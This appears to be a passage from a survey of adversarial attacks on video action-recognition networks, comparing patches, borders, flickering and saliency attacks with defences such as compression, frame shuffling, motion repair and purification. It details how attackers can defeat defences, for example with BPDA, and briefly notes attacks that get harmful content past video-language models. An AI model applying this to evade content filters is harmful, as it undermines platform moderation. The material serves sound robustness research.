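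There is little evidence that people overlook the comments. Chen and colleagues showed one example in which a saliency map, which estimates where a viewer looks first, highlighted the square far more than the comments. They did not test viewers. Scrolling text also looks natural only on sites where comments normally scroll over the video.

### Logos and less visible patches

A logo would work as a disguise in more videos, because many carry one in a corner. The closest precedent that Chen and colleagues describe is a 2020 attack by Jia and colleagues on still images, which disguises the perturbation as a watermark. On video, a logo normally stays in one place and keeps the same colours in every frame. An attacker could adjust its position, size and opacity through queries, as with the comments, or use masked PGD to alter its colours slightly. The fooling rates for comments do not apply directly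 to logos, because four comments spread over the frame can cover several parts of the action, while a corner logo covers little of it. A site that crops the frame may also remove the logo.

Another approach is to make the patch itself hard to see. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) tested such a patch on image classification and face recognition and compared it with other attacks, including masked PGD.

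### Printed and filmed patches

Lo and Patel class rectangles and borders as "physically realizable" attacks, by which they mean digital representations of attacks on real objects rather than filmed attacks. Their rectangle could not exist as a printed object, because its position and colours change in every frame.

A printed patch has the same colours throughout the video, which leaves 3,675 values to optimise for a 35 by 35 patch, compared with 58,800 if the colours could change in each of 16 frames. The patch also has to work in different lighting and when movement of the camera or the wearer shifts, shrinks and tilts it. A patch with r = 0.10 spans almost a third of the frame's height, so it would have to be about 63 centimetres tall if the camera covers a scene two metres high.

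The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes a patch attack that accounts for some of this variation and accepts videos. It trains one patch while randomly resizing it and rotating it, by default by up to 22.5 degrees, and one version can add perspective distortion. The user can also restrict the patch's centre to a chosen area, such as a shirt.

The printed attacks that Lo and Patel describe come from other tasks. Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on eyeglass frames to fool face recognition, and Brown and colleagues made a patch that causes a classifier to mislabel an object next to it. Armory's DAPRICOT test simulates printed patches using photographs of green screens in 15 real scenes, taken at three distances, three heights and three camera angles. Software replaces each green screen with a patch and adjusts the patch to match the recorded lighting.

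The attack succeeds in this test when an object detector reports the patch as a particular object that isn't there. According to Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, masked PGD succeeded in 99% of 100 cases, and in 97% with the smallest patches. Robust DPatch, another patch attack, succeeded in 56%. These results show that a patch can still fool a detector under realistic simulated changes in angle and light. The tests did not include the errors that a printer and a second camera would add, and they used single photographs rather than moving scenes.

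The video results in this section, from Lo and Patel's rectangles to the scrolling comments, are all digital. This makes no difference to an attacker who uploads a video, because the patch goes straight into the file. An attacker facing a live camera has to use a physical object, so the digital figures probably overstate how well the attack would work, for the same reason that per-clip borders are stronger than universal ones.

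## How strong the families are on the same classifier

A fair comparison of attack families needs the same network and the same clips for each. Three groups ran such comparisons on UCF101 between 2020 and 2022, using undefended 3D convolutional networks and attackers with full access to the gradients. Most of the attacks cut accuracy from about 90% to under 10%. Undefended networks of that period evidently failed against almost any family, but the accuracies are so close to zero that it is hard to tell which family is strongest.

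### Three test beds

Armory ran saliency attacks, patches, borders and flickering on 100 clips, with three budgets for each. The patches and borders cover 10%, 15% or 20% of the frame. The saliency attacks can change each pixel by up to 0.004, 0.008 or 0.015 of the colour range, or about 1, 2 or 4 levels out of 255. The published table doesn't give the number or size of the steps, and the documentation refers readers to the configuration files for them.

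Kinfu and Vidal tested the same families on 100 clips with a 3D ResNeXt-101 and reported one average over three settings for each family. They also ran PGD with a tuned step size on the full clip, using the UCF101 test set of 3,783 videos.

Lo and Patel used the same type of network for the five-step attacks from the previous two sections. One was full-clip PGD limited to 4 levels. The other three could use the full colour range but changed only a 30 by 30 rectangle, a 10-pixel border or 100 scattered pixels per frame.

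The table gives the accuracy that remained. Ranges cover the different budgets, and a dash means that the group did not report that attack.

| Attack | Armory, MARS | Kinfu and Vidal, 3D ResNeXt-101 | Lo and Patel, 3D ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| PGD on the full clip | – | 1.9% to 2.7% | 3.3% |
| One-shot saliency | 0% | 0.0% | – |
| Iterative saliency | 0% | 0.0% | – |
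| Border | 0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Patch | 0% to 2% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Scattered pixels | – | – | 8.4% |
| Flickering | 37% to 51% | 42.3% | – |

The two flickering results may not be independent. Armory's three flickering settings left accuracy at 51%, 39% and 37%. These average 42.3%, the same figure Kinfu and Vidal report for a different network. The match could be chance, and the two groups' patch results differ.

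### Flickering, the weakest attack in the table

In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor create a flicker by shifting the colour of each frame uniformly, with one offset each for red, green and blue that can change from frame to frame. The attacker therefore adjusts only 48 values for a 16-frame clip, compared with 602,112 in a PGD attack on the full clip.

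For a single clip, the attack solves

minimise λ · (β₁D₁(δ) + β₂D₂(δ)) + ℓ(F(X + δ), y) over δ.

The thickness penalty D₁ is the average squared offset. The roughness penalty D₂ grows when the offset changes quickly between frames or when that change speeds up or reverses. The constants λ, β₁ and β₂ weight the penalties.

The loss ℓ depends on the gap

g = (probability of the true label) − (highest probability of any other label) + m,

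where m is the lead that the attacker asks for. The loss equals g while the true label is ahead, g²/m once another label has overtaken it by less than m, and zero after that. Suppose m is 0.05. If the true label has a probability of 0.60 and the runner-up 0.30, g and the loss are both 0.35. At 0.40 against 0.42, g is 0.03 and the loss is only 0.018. At 0.35 against 0.45 the loss is zero, and the optimiser just makes the flicker fainter.

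Thickness and roughness trade off against each other. When Pony and colleagues penalised only thickness on one juggling video, the flicker had an average offset of 2.97% of the colour range and an average change between frames of 4.84%. Penalising only roughness instead raised the offset to 7.45% and lowered the change to 2.20%. They judged the thicker but smoother flicker less noticeable.

On single clips from Kinetics-400, flickering attacks fooled I3D every time, with an average offset of about 1% of the range, or 2.5 colour levels. They fooled R(2+1)D, a network that splits each 3D filter into a spatial and a temporal part, on 93% of clips with an average offset of 2.4%. Armory's flickering attack fooled MARS on only about 45% to 60% of the clips that MARS had labelled correctly.

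The small number of values can't explain that gap by itself, because the attacker has only 48 values on R(2+1)D, which takes 16 frames. The penalty may account for some of it. Armory's settings differ in one weight, presumably λ, which falls from 4 to 2 to 1. The first reduction lowered accuracy by 12 points and the second by two, so weakening the penalty further might not lower it much more. The network, the dataset or the number of iterations could explain the rest. So flickering is weak in these two test beds, but not on every network.

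A flicker whose offsets stay within ε is also a permitted perturbation for full-clip PGD with the same ε, so the best full-clip perturbation must raise the loss at least as much as the best flicker. Flickering is attractive because an attacker can produce it with light. Pony and colleagues used a colour-changing LED bulb to fool I3D on camera, and in one example the label changed from "ironing" to "drawing". The network reads 90 frames at a time, so the label changed only some time after the flicker began.

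### Why results near zero cannot rank the families

Armory's accuracies of 0% under the smallest border and 2% under the smallest patch are too close to show which attack is stronger. With only 100 clips, getting none correct is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 3% at 95% confidence.

The ranking of the attacks also changes between test beds. In Kinfu and Vidal's results, the border was stronger, leaving 0.0% of videos correctly classified against the patch's 7.0%. In Lo and Patel's results, the rectangle was stronger, leaving 0.5% against the border's 1.6%, although the border covers over four times as much of the frame. If Lo and Patel used the full UCF101 test set, those percentages correspond to about 19 and 61 videos, a difference too large to be due to chance. But it may reflect how they ran the attacks, since the rectangle moves to a new place in each frame and five steps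 may suit one mask better than the other.

Averages also hide part of the result. An average of 7.0% over three patch settings could mean 7% for each, which would suggest that a group of clips resists patches of any size. It could also mean 21% for the smallest patch and zero for the other two, which would suggest that the smallest patch was too small.

A clip that the network classifies correctly under one family of attack may be misclassified under another. Lo and Patel measured union accuracy, the share of clips that the network labels correctly both clean and under each of the four attacks, and found 0.0%. Accuracy under the rectangle attack alone was 0.5%, so practically all of the clips still classified correctly under that attack were misclassified under at least one other. An attacker who can choose a different family for each clip therefore almost always succeeds, and a ranking of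 the families matters little to that attacker.

### The smallest budget and the number of frames

When several attacks all reduce accuracy to zero, one way to compare them is to shrink the budget until they start to fail. The family that still works with the smallest budget is the strongest by this measure, though the comparison only holds within one kind of budget. Armory's budgets mostly start too high for this. Saliency attacks reduced accuracy to zero with changes of a single colour level, and borders did so with 10% of the frame, but the smallest budget that works could be much lower for both. Patches reduced accuracy to zero at 15% and failed on only two clips at 10%.

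Testing a wider range of budgets is more informative. The universal border of Żołna and colleagues, for example, gained most of its effect between widths of 1 and 4 pixels. Kinfu and Vidal raised the limit of full-clip PGD from 4 to 15 levels, but accuracy only fell from 2.65% to 1.89%, or from about 100 correctly classified videos to 72. Nearly all the drop in accuracy must have happened below 4 levels, where they did not test.

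When several attacks all reduce accuracy to near zero, the number of frames they alter can still distinguish them. In the optical-flow experiments of Inkawhich and colleagues, the one-shot attack altered 11 frames, and the iterative attacks needed only two or three of those. Armory's table lists 0% accuracy for both kinds of attack and gives no frame counts. Frame counts are of limited use for comparing families, because borders, patches and flickering alter every frame by design, and a border on only a few chosen frames would be a different attack.

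### Top-5 accuracy

For each attack, Armory reports top-5 accuracy, the share of clips whose true label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels. This can distinguish a narrowly misclassified clip from one whose true label the network ranks far down. The table lists budgets from smallest to largest or, for flickering, penalties from heaviest to lightest.

| Attack on MARS | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
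|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flickering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Iterative saliency | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Patch | 61% | 42% | 28% |
| One-shot saliency | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Border | 25% | 19% | 19% |

Random guessing among 101 labels would put the true label in the top five about 5% of the time. Even the widest border therefore leaves some evidence of the action in the network's scores.

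The two saliency attacks have the same per-pixel limit and both reduce accuracy to 0%, but their top-5 results differ by at least 70 points. The iterative attack stops as soon as the label is wrong, whereas the one-shot attack alters the whole clip regardless. A larger ε does not change the iterative result, since a small change was already enough. The iterative attack's top-5 result of 96% therefore reflects its stopping rule, and the attack might be able to do more damage without it. Flickering has a similar rule in its loss, which drops to zero once the wrong label leads by m. This may be why the true label always stayed in the top five.

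A label can also lose nearly all its probability and still be in the top five. In *adversarial action recognition.ipynb*, an example notebook for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the network labels a clip "Basketball" with a probability of 72.5%, and its fifth choice has only 0.7%. A site that flagged every video with a forbidden label in the top five would have caught most of the clips altered by iterative saliency, but it would also flag many more innocent videos.

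Patches and borders are the most directly comparable attacks in the table because they were tested on the same network and clips and cover the same area. The border lowered top-5 accuracy more at every size. When the attacks cover 10% of the frame, the difference is 36 points, which is too large to attribute to chance in a sample of 100 clips. At 20%, the difference is nine points, which could be chance.

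The border's advantage may come from how much of the network's final grid it touches. If that grid is the 4 by 4 one described in the section on borders, a thin border touches 12 of the 16 cells, while a 35-pixel patch usually touches four. The patch can dominate the cells it covers, but it must still outweigh the rest. A larger patch reaches more of the grid, which fits the steady fall from 61% to 28%. This explanation is untested, and a difference in the number of steps could also favour one attack.

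### How much each attack may change

The l2 norm puts the permitted changes of different families on one scale, although it does not make the budgets equivalent. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1. If an attacker may change n values by at most ε each, the largest possible l2 norm is

√(n · ε²) = ε√n.

A 112 by 112 colour frame has 37,632 values, so the L2 norm of a full-frame PGD perturbation with ε = 4/255 can reach (4/255) × √37,632, or about 3, per frame. A 10-pixel border contains 112² − 92² = 4,080 pixels, or 12,240 values, so with ε = 1 the bound is √12,240, or about 111. The table gives these bounds for Lo and Patel's attacks and the accuracy on both of their networks.

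| Attack | Free values per frame | Largest l2 norm | Typical total change | 3D ResNeXt-101 | 3D Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 37,632 | 3 | 590 | 3.3% | 11.5% |
| 100 scattered pixels | 300 | 17 | 150 | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| 30 by 30 rectangle | 2,700 | 52 | 1,350 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 10-pixel border | 12,240 | 111 | 6,120 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

For a clip of 40 frames, all the l2 figures grow by a factor of √40, or about 6.3. The figures for the three full-range attacks are upper bounds that can rarely be reached on real frames, because only a pixel value of 0 or 1 can change by the whole range. A mid-grey pixel can change by at most half the range, so a frame of such pixels would have half the norm.

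Full-frame PGD has by far the smallest l2 norm of the attacks, but on the 3D ResNeXt-101 it was stronger than the scattered pixels, whose l2 norm is almost six times as large. An attack's l2 norm therefore doesn't determine its strength. Concentrating the same total change in fewer values makes the l2 norm larger. For example, moving one value by 1 gives an l2 norm of 1, while moving 64 values by 1/64 each gives an l2 norm of 1/8.

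The total is closer to what a gradient attack exploits, because the rise in loss is proportional to it under the straight-line estimate from the section on patches. The typical totals in the table assume that a value allowed to change across the full range moves by half that range on average. They correctly predict that scattered pixels are weaker than PGD on the 3D ResNeXt-101, and that rectangles and borders are stronger than both. They do not predict that the rectangle is stronger than the border, or that PGD is slightly weaker than scattered pixels on the Wide ResNet.

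The same point about l2 is clearer in Armory's results. On a frame of this size, a saliency attack with ε = 0.004 can reach an l2 norm of about 0.8, while a 3-pixel border covering a tenth of the frame can reach about 63. The one-shot saliency attack changed every pixel almost invisibly and left top-5 accuracy at 26%. The border attack had complete control of a visible strip and left it at 25%, so the two did about the same damage even though the border's l2 limit is 80 times as large.

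None of Lo and Patel's four sets of allowed perturbations contains another, so mathematics alone does not determine which attack is stronger. For example, PGD can change the centre of the frame only slightly, while the border attack can change its strip completely but cannot touch the centre. The ranking is guaranteed only when one set contains another, as when a thick border covers a thinner one.

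### Step size and the strength of PGD

The set of permitted perturbations determines how strong the best attack can be, but the optimiser still has to find that attack. Kinfu and Vidal found that only a narrow range of step sizes, around their best value of α ≈ 0.2(ε + 1), produced a strong attack.

An attack's steps can be too small for it to reach its limit, ε. If it starts from a clean clip, no pixel value can change by more than the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The table shows this calculation for ε = 8.

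| Step size α | Farthest possible change after 5 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 level | 4 levels |
| 0.9 | 4.5 levels | 8 levels |
| 1.8 | 8 levels | 8 levels |

With α = 0.2 and five steps, an attack that nominally allows 8 levels is really an attack with a limit of 1. The rule of Kinfu and Vidal avoids this. The number of steps needed to go from zero to ε is

ε / (0.2(ε + 1)) = 5ε/(ε + 1),

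which is always below 5. Going from one end of the permitted range to the other takes twice as long, so an attacker who wants to correct early mistakes should allow at least ten steps.

Larger steps reach the limit quickly, but the values then jump back and forth and cannot settle at a point between the extremes where the loss might be higher. Kinfu and Vidal found that the attack weakened again above the best step size. After ten epochs of adversarial training, the same step size was still best, although a wider range worked nearly as well. A step size tuned on the undefended network was therefore a reasonable choice for the trained one too, at least for this network and ε = 8.

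Poor tuning is hard to detect when accuracy is near zero. On the 3D ResNeXt-101, the tuned attack at ε = 4 reduced accuracy to 2.65% and Lo and Patel's five-step attack reduced it to 3.3%, a small difference that could easily come from the separately trained networks. On the Wide ResNet, the five-step attack left accuracy at 11.5%. That network may be harder to fool with faint noise, or the attack may suit it less well, and only a search over step sizes would show which. A weak optimiser can also rank the families wrongly if it handles one mask better than another.

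### Other networks and datasets

The small differences between families can disappear on another dataset. On HMDB51, the 3D ResNeXt-101 classified 65.1% of clean clips correctly. Lo and Patel's PGD, rectangle and border attacks all reduced that accuracy to 0.0%, and their scattered-pixel attack reduced it to 0.3%.

The flickering results show more clearly how networks differ, because Pony and colleagues tested the attack on four networks at several strengths. They computed one universal flicker for each network on Kinetics-400 and capped its largest offset. R3D, MC3 and R(2+1)D, which are 18-layer networks that combine space and time in different ways, took 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels. I3D took 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. The table shows the fooling rates.

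| Largest offset, share of colour range | I3D | R(2+1)D | R3D | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2% | 23.3% | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 47.2% | 70.4% | 55.3% |
| 15% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 83.4% | 73.3% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 79.0% | 90.3% | 77.1% |

MC3 was the easiest network to fool at an attack strength of 5% and the hardest at 20%, so a test at only one strength could have supported either conclusion. Two attack families could swap ranks in the same way, and the three test beds would not show it if both families had already pushed accuracy to its lowest level.

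These universal flickers also use much larger offsets than the ones made for single clips. The version that fooled I3D on 93% of videos had an average offset of 15.5% of the range, while the single-clip attack needed about 1%. At such sizes, part of the damage comes from the flicker itself rather than from the optimised order of colours. When Pony and colleagues shuffled the 20% pattern across frames and colour channels, it still fooled between 39% and 58% of videos, depending on the network. Without a random control like this, it is hard to tell how much the optimisation contributed. A flicker computed on R(2+1)D fooled R3D on 74.6% of videos, compared with 57.6% for the shuffled pattern and 90.3% for the flicker computed on R3D itself.

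### Newer attacks and newer models

Some attacks from 2026 still use the older networks for their main measurements. *FeatureFool*, for example, reports success rates on C3D and I3D for UCF101, HMDB51 and Kinetics-400. One paper is not enough to establish current practice, and the 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues includes transformers.

The attack does not query its target and has no access to the target's gradients. It computes a pattern from the frame with the most motion and adds that pattern at a chosen strength. *FeatureFool* gives these figures for UCF101.

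| Strength | Success on C3D | Success on I3D | Similarity to the clean video on C3D (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 30% | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 74% | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 88% | 91% | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 96% | 95% | 0.30 |

The rates near 95% require a perturbation that badly damages the picture. At strength 0.4, the paper reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 29 decibels on C3D, which corresponds to a typical change of 9 colour levels per value. That is about 7 per frame on the l2 scale used above, more than twice the limit for PGD at 4/255.

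C3D classified 83.5% of clean UCF101 clips correctly. If the success rate counts only those clips, about 25% of all clips were still classified correctly after the attack, compared with 2% to 3% for white-box PGD on the 3D ResNeXt-101. The networks differ, but most of the gap is probably because the attack on C3D had no access to the network's gradients. The I3D in these tests was much weaker than the networks of the three test beds, classifying only 61.7% of clean clips correctly on UCF101 and 47.9% on HMDB51. High success rates against it may not carry over to better classifiers.

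*FeatureFool* also claims that its videos can get harmful content past video-language models. The supplement gives an example of a different failure, in which one description of a video has a woman brushing her hair in front of a mirror and another has her covering her face, possibly to avoid being seen. The paper attributes the invented content to the perturbation, but a single example can't establish a failure rate.

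Earlier sections described tests of newer models, such as *VidDoS* on video-language models and Pan and colleagues' sparse attacks on the transformer MViT. These tests used different attacks, goals and budgets, so their results cannot be added as a transformer column to the table of the three test beds.

Whether a border would still beat a patch of equal area on a transformer is therefore uncertain. A border covering 10% of a 224 by 224 pixel TimeSformer frame touches 52 of the 196 tokens, while a square patch of the same area touches 25 to 36. But the border controls only a thin strip of most of its tokens, while the patch controls many of its tokens completely, and attention may give those tokens a large weight throughout the clip.

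## Compression, purification and detection: which families they stop

A video site can clean clips before classification, or flag suspicious ones, without retraining the classifier. Most defences of this kind assume that the perturbation is faint or that it changes from frame to frame. Neither assumption holds if the attacker uses a patch or border in strong colours and keeps it the same in every frame.

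### Video compression

Armory's baseline defence for UCF101 compresses and decompresses each clip before MARS classifies it. Compression left accuracy on clean clips at 92% to 93%. The table gives accuracy under attack with this defence. For flickering, the columns run from the heaviest penalty to the lightest.

| Attack | Smallest budget | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative saliency | 81% | 47% | 23% |
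| One-shot saliency | 79% | 46% | 21% |
| Border | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Patch | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Flickering | 44% | 40% | 38% |

Without compression, both saliency attacks reduced accuracy to 0%. Compression therefore undoes most saliency attacks that change pixels by one colour level, but only about a fifth of those that change them by four. It has almost no effect on border, patch and flickering attacks.

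The difference comes from how a codec saves space. It predicts each block of pixels from nearby blocks or frames, and describes the remaining error as a mix of coarse and fine patterns. It then divides each pattern's strength by a step size and rounds the result. Suppose the step is 10 and a fine pattern has strength 1 in the clean clip. If faint noise raises that to 4, the codec still rounds it to zero and the noise disappears. If a patch raises it to 301, it becomes 300. Rounding changes a value by at most half a step, so it can erase a small change but barely affects a large one. Flickering also survives, but because it shifts the average colour of a block. That is the coarsest pattern, and codecs preserve it well because viewers easily notice errors in it.

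Armory found the same split on satellite photographs. JPEG compression raised accuracy under a universal perturbation from 6% to 40%, but accuracy under a universal patch fell from 23% to 21%. Armory computed both attacks on the undefended network, so the patch survived compression without being designed to.

Kinfu and Vidal also tested compression and report averages over three settings: 48.6% for one-shot saliency, 50.0% for iterative saliency, 40.3% for flickering, 10.0% for borders and 7.0% for patches. The patch figure is the same as without compression. Armory's three settings average 48.7%, 50.3% and 40.7% for the first three attacks. These are so close to Kinfu and Vidal's figures that the two sets may not be independent, as with the undefended flickering results. The border and patch figures differ between the two sets but are low in both.

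### Whether the attack allowed for compression

An attacker who knows about the compression would like to compute gradients through it, but rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this. The attacker runs the real defence g on the clip, and then computes the gradient as if g had returned its input unchanged:

∇ₓ L(F(g(X)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(F(z), y), evaluated at z = g(X).

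This approximation is the default for defences that process the input in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, according to the documentation for its *art.defences.preprocessor* module. Kinfu and Vidal cite the toolbox as the source of their compression defence. Armory's rules for UCF101 call for adaptive attacks, but its documentation doesn't state whether the attacks in the baseline table accounted for compression.

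The results suggest that the iterative attack checked the label of the compressed clip and kept altering frames until that label changed. Iterative saliency stops at the first wrong label, so if it had checked only uncompressed clips, compressing the finished clips should have undone many of the narrow errors and restored accuracy much more than under the one-shot attack. Instead, accuracy under the two attacks differs by no more than two points at every budget. The top-5 results also fit this explanation. With compression, the true label stayed in the top five for at least 99% of clips under the iterative attack, but for only 74% under the strongest one-shot attack.

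Even so, an attack with more steps, tuned for the compressed classifier, might regain some of the effectiveness lost at one colour level, so the 79% to 81% is better read as an upper estimate of the protection.

### Consistency between neighbouring frames

AdvIT, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2019, was the first detector designed for video. Song, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, describe how they ran it:

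1. Estimate the optical flow between a frame and each of the three frames before it.
2. Use the flow to move the pixels of the earlier frames, which gives three reconstructions of the current frame.
3. Score how inconsistent the reconstructions are with the real frame.
4. Flag the video if the average score over five frames exceeds 1.

Noise that changes from frame to frame does not follow the motion of the scene, so the reconstructions differ from the real frame. A static border does not move, so the flow should leave it in place, and each reconstruction would then contain the same border as the real frame. The classifier would give both the same wrong label, and the score would stay low. The same applies to a static patch. A border recomputed for every frame should be easier to detect.

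Song and colleagues' results for other attacks support this reasoning, though they did not test AdvIT on borders. AdvIT detected only 9% to 31% of attacked videos. They attribute this low rate to attacks that keep the perturbation consistent over time. AdvIT took about 434 milliseconds per video on C3D, compared with 6 milliseconds for the classifier alone.

*PAT* (2021) instead trains a network to classify individual frames as clean or adversarial. On a mixture of sparse and dense attacks, it reached an AUC of 94.2%. The AUC is the probability that a random attacked video gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. To limit false alarms, *PAT* flags a video only if at least three frames look adversarial. An attacker who alters only one or two frames therefore escapes detection even if the network recognises every altered frame, and several attacks described in earlier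 sections need no more than that.

### Rebuilding suspect frames

A defence by Jia and colleagues repairs the frames that a detector flags. According to Lo and Patel, it reconstructs perturbed frames from adjacent clean ones and then denoises the result. They note that Jia and colleagues tested it only against black-box attacks. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2022) add in *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* that the tests included no adaptive attack.

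This approach suits an attack on a single frame, since both neighbours are clean. It doesn't remove a border θ that also appears in the frames before and after, because averaging them gives (θ + θ)/2 = θ. An attack on several consecutive frames causes a milder problem, because the nearest clean frame may show a different moment of the action.

### Temporal shuffling

Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, put the frames in random order before classification. This is possible because the classifiers they tested rely surprisingly little on motion. On 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that four networks all classified correctly, replacing each clip with copies of one of its frames reduced accuracy from 100% to between 62% and 69%. Shuffling the frames reduced it less.

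Perturbations depend much more on frame order. The group attacked every frame using 30 gradient-sign steps and changes of at most 4 colour levels, then shuffled the frames of the attacked clips. Accuracy rose from less than 10% to more than 50% on I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN. It recovered less on X3D, which takes 16 frames instead of 32.

Shuffling also moves a perturbed frame away from the position the attacker designed it for. Eight of I3D's 32 frame positions are weak, so after a full shuffle a single perturbed frame lands in a weak position only a quarter of the time.

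Shuffling the frames does not change a perturbation that is identical in every frame. Hwang and colleagues computed such static perturbations to find out how much an attack depends on changing over time. The table gives the accuracy before any shuffling.

| Network | Perturbation varies by frame | Same perturbation in every frame |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3% | 17.9% |
| SlowFast | 2.3% | 27.5% |
| ir-CSN | 8.3% | 26.6% |
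| X3D | 1.8% | 8.3% |

The static version is weaker but still fools the networks on more than 70% of videos. Shuffling the frames reorders the scene but leaves the perturbation unchanged. Because these networks depend so little on frame order, most of the attack's effect would probably remain, though this experiment did not shuffle the static clips.

The perturbations in the table are faint, whereas a border can use the full colour range. The universal border of Żołna and colleagues is also static, so shuffling the frames would not change it. An attacker who wants the border or patch to change between frames could average the gradient over many random frame orders, which favours perturbations that work in any order.

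### Motion-based repair

Zhang and colleagues defend a classifier that takes optical flow as input. They noticed that attacks on the label also corrupt the estimated flow, even though the attacker did not aim for that. If the flow is right, using it to warp frame t + 1 back should reproduce frame t. The defence measures how far this fails and searches for a correction r that reduces the error:

minimise L_MC(X + r) over r, with no value of r larger than 12 colour levels.

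The motion-consistency loss, L_MC, adds the warping error to a penalty on flow that is not smooth. The search takes 20 gradient steps and needs no labels or attacked training examples. On 1,000 UCF101 clips, the defence raised accuracy under full-clip PGD with a limit of 8 levels from 10.5% to 73.9%, but lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 84.0%. With a limit of 16 levels, the defended accuracy was 54.5%. The defence also raised accuracy from 34.3% to 76.6% against an attack on one frame and, on 200 clips, from 34.0% to 79.5% against flickering. For the one-frame attack, however, adding random noise to the video was enough to restore accuracy to 59.1%.

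Zhang and colleagues then tried three adaptive attacks on 200 clips, each limited to 8 levels. The first kept the motion-consistency loss low while raising the classifier's loss. The second kept the estimated flow close to the original. The third used BPDA, which runs the full repair but treats it as the identity when computing gradients. The last column shows results with further motion constraints, such as flow computed backwards and between distant frames.

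| Attack | No defence | Basic repair | Repair with more constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps motion loss low | 28.0% | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Keeps flow unchanged | 64.5% | 68.5% | 72.5% |
| BPDA | 18.5% | 20.5% | 25.5% |

Zhang and colleagues call the defence robust under strong adaptive attacks, and it keeps a seven-point advantage under BPDA. For a site, though, it is more useful to compare the BPDA result with the 73.9% from the ordinary PGD test, because this shows that an attacker who accounts for the repair when computing the attack removes most of its benefit.

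Zhang and colleagues did not include borders or patches in their main tests. A static border pixel has the same value in frames t and t + 1 and an optical flow of zero, so its warping error is |θ − θ| = 0, which leaves the repair nothing to correct. Even if the repair does alter the pixel, 12 levels cannot cancel a change of 100 or more. A static border may still be a poor attack on this classifier, because the network receives only flow and the border doesn't move. Preprocessing could also remove the border, since it resizes videos to 300 by 400 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224, discarding at least 38 pixels on every side.

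### Compressive sensing

SecVid, a defence by Song and colleagues, rebuilds each frame from a limited set of vectors. A small convolutional network first turns the frame into a sparse code, in which most values are close to zero. SecVid then replaces each vector in that code with the nearest of 1,024 typical vectors, found beforehand by clustering the codes of training videos, and a second network reconstructs the frame. Training uses only clean videos, with a loss that also penalises inconsistent motion between frames.

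A codec preserves any large change, whatever it looks like. But SecVid's vocabulary comes from ordinary footage, so a pattern unlike anything in that footage has no close match and may come out looking more natural, which could help against some patches. Under one universal-noise attack on C3D, SecVid restored the right label on 92.3% of UCF101 clips with its clustering step and 50.0% without it.

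Song and colleagues tested SecVid against three black-box attacks that change the whole clip: StyleFool, which alters colours and textures and then adds noise; U3D, which adds universal noise patterns; and Geo-Trap, which uses geometric transformations to search for a perturbation. Across two classifiers (C3D and I3D) and two datasets (UCF101 and HMDB51), SecVid restored the correct label on 79% to 100% of the test clips, all of which had fooled the undefended classifier. It lowered clean accuracy by two to five percentage points and slowed classification by a factor of 1.7 to 4.4.

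Song and colleagues also ran what they call an adaptive attack, placing a square of random noise over 5% of each frame. SecVid gave the right label on 72% to 89% of those videos. This is encouraging, but they do not mention computing a gradient through the defence, and the square covers half the area of Armory's smallest patch. Choosing the nearest vector blocks gradients as rounding does, so BPDA would be the obvious next test. They expect SecVid to stop white-box attacks just as well, but they did not test any white-box, border or saliency attacks.

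### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step. To purify a frame, the defender adds enough noise to drown out the perturbation, and the model then removes both. Kinfu and Vidal's cleaning network is also meant to remove perturbations, but it takes only one pass. The next section covers it together with adversarial training.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.03, and added noise with a typical size of 0.1 hides it well. A patch might change pixels by 0.5, which is five times the size of that noise. Enough noise to hide the patch would also hide much of the scene, and the purification model would have to fill in whatever it could not recover. This suggests that purification should work less well against patches than against faint perturbations, but there is little evidence either way.

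Song and colleagues ran DiffPure, a purifier for still images, on each frame separately. It restored the correct label for 54% to 71% of clips under the three whole-clip attacks and for 65% to 72% under the noise square. So the square was no harder to remove than the other perturbations, though nobody had optimised its colours. DiffPure also made classification 43 to 74 times slower.

Purifying frames one by one can make the result flicker. Newer methods for video therefore convert the whole clip into noise along a path that keeps the frames consistent, and correct the clip in both space and time as they remove the noise. The final label comes from a vote among the classifier's predictions for several intermediate versions of the clip. Unlike most earlier defences, this approach has been tested against adaptive attacks as well as black-box ones. However, a static border is the same in every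 frame, so enforcing consistency between frames does not by itself remove it.

### Comparison with a second model

Mumcu and Yilmaz, in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, compare the classifier's answer with that of CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. Their detector, VLAD, matches 32 frames of the video with the names of all the classes, averages the scores and turns them into probabilities c. If p is the classifier's own set of probabilities, the detection score is

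α = ½ [ D(p‖c) + D(c‖p) ],

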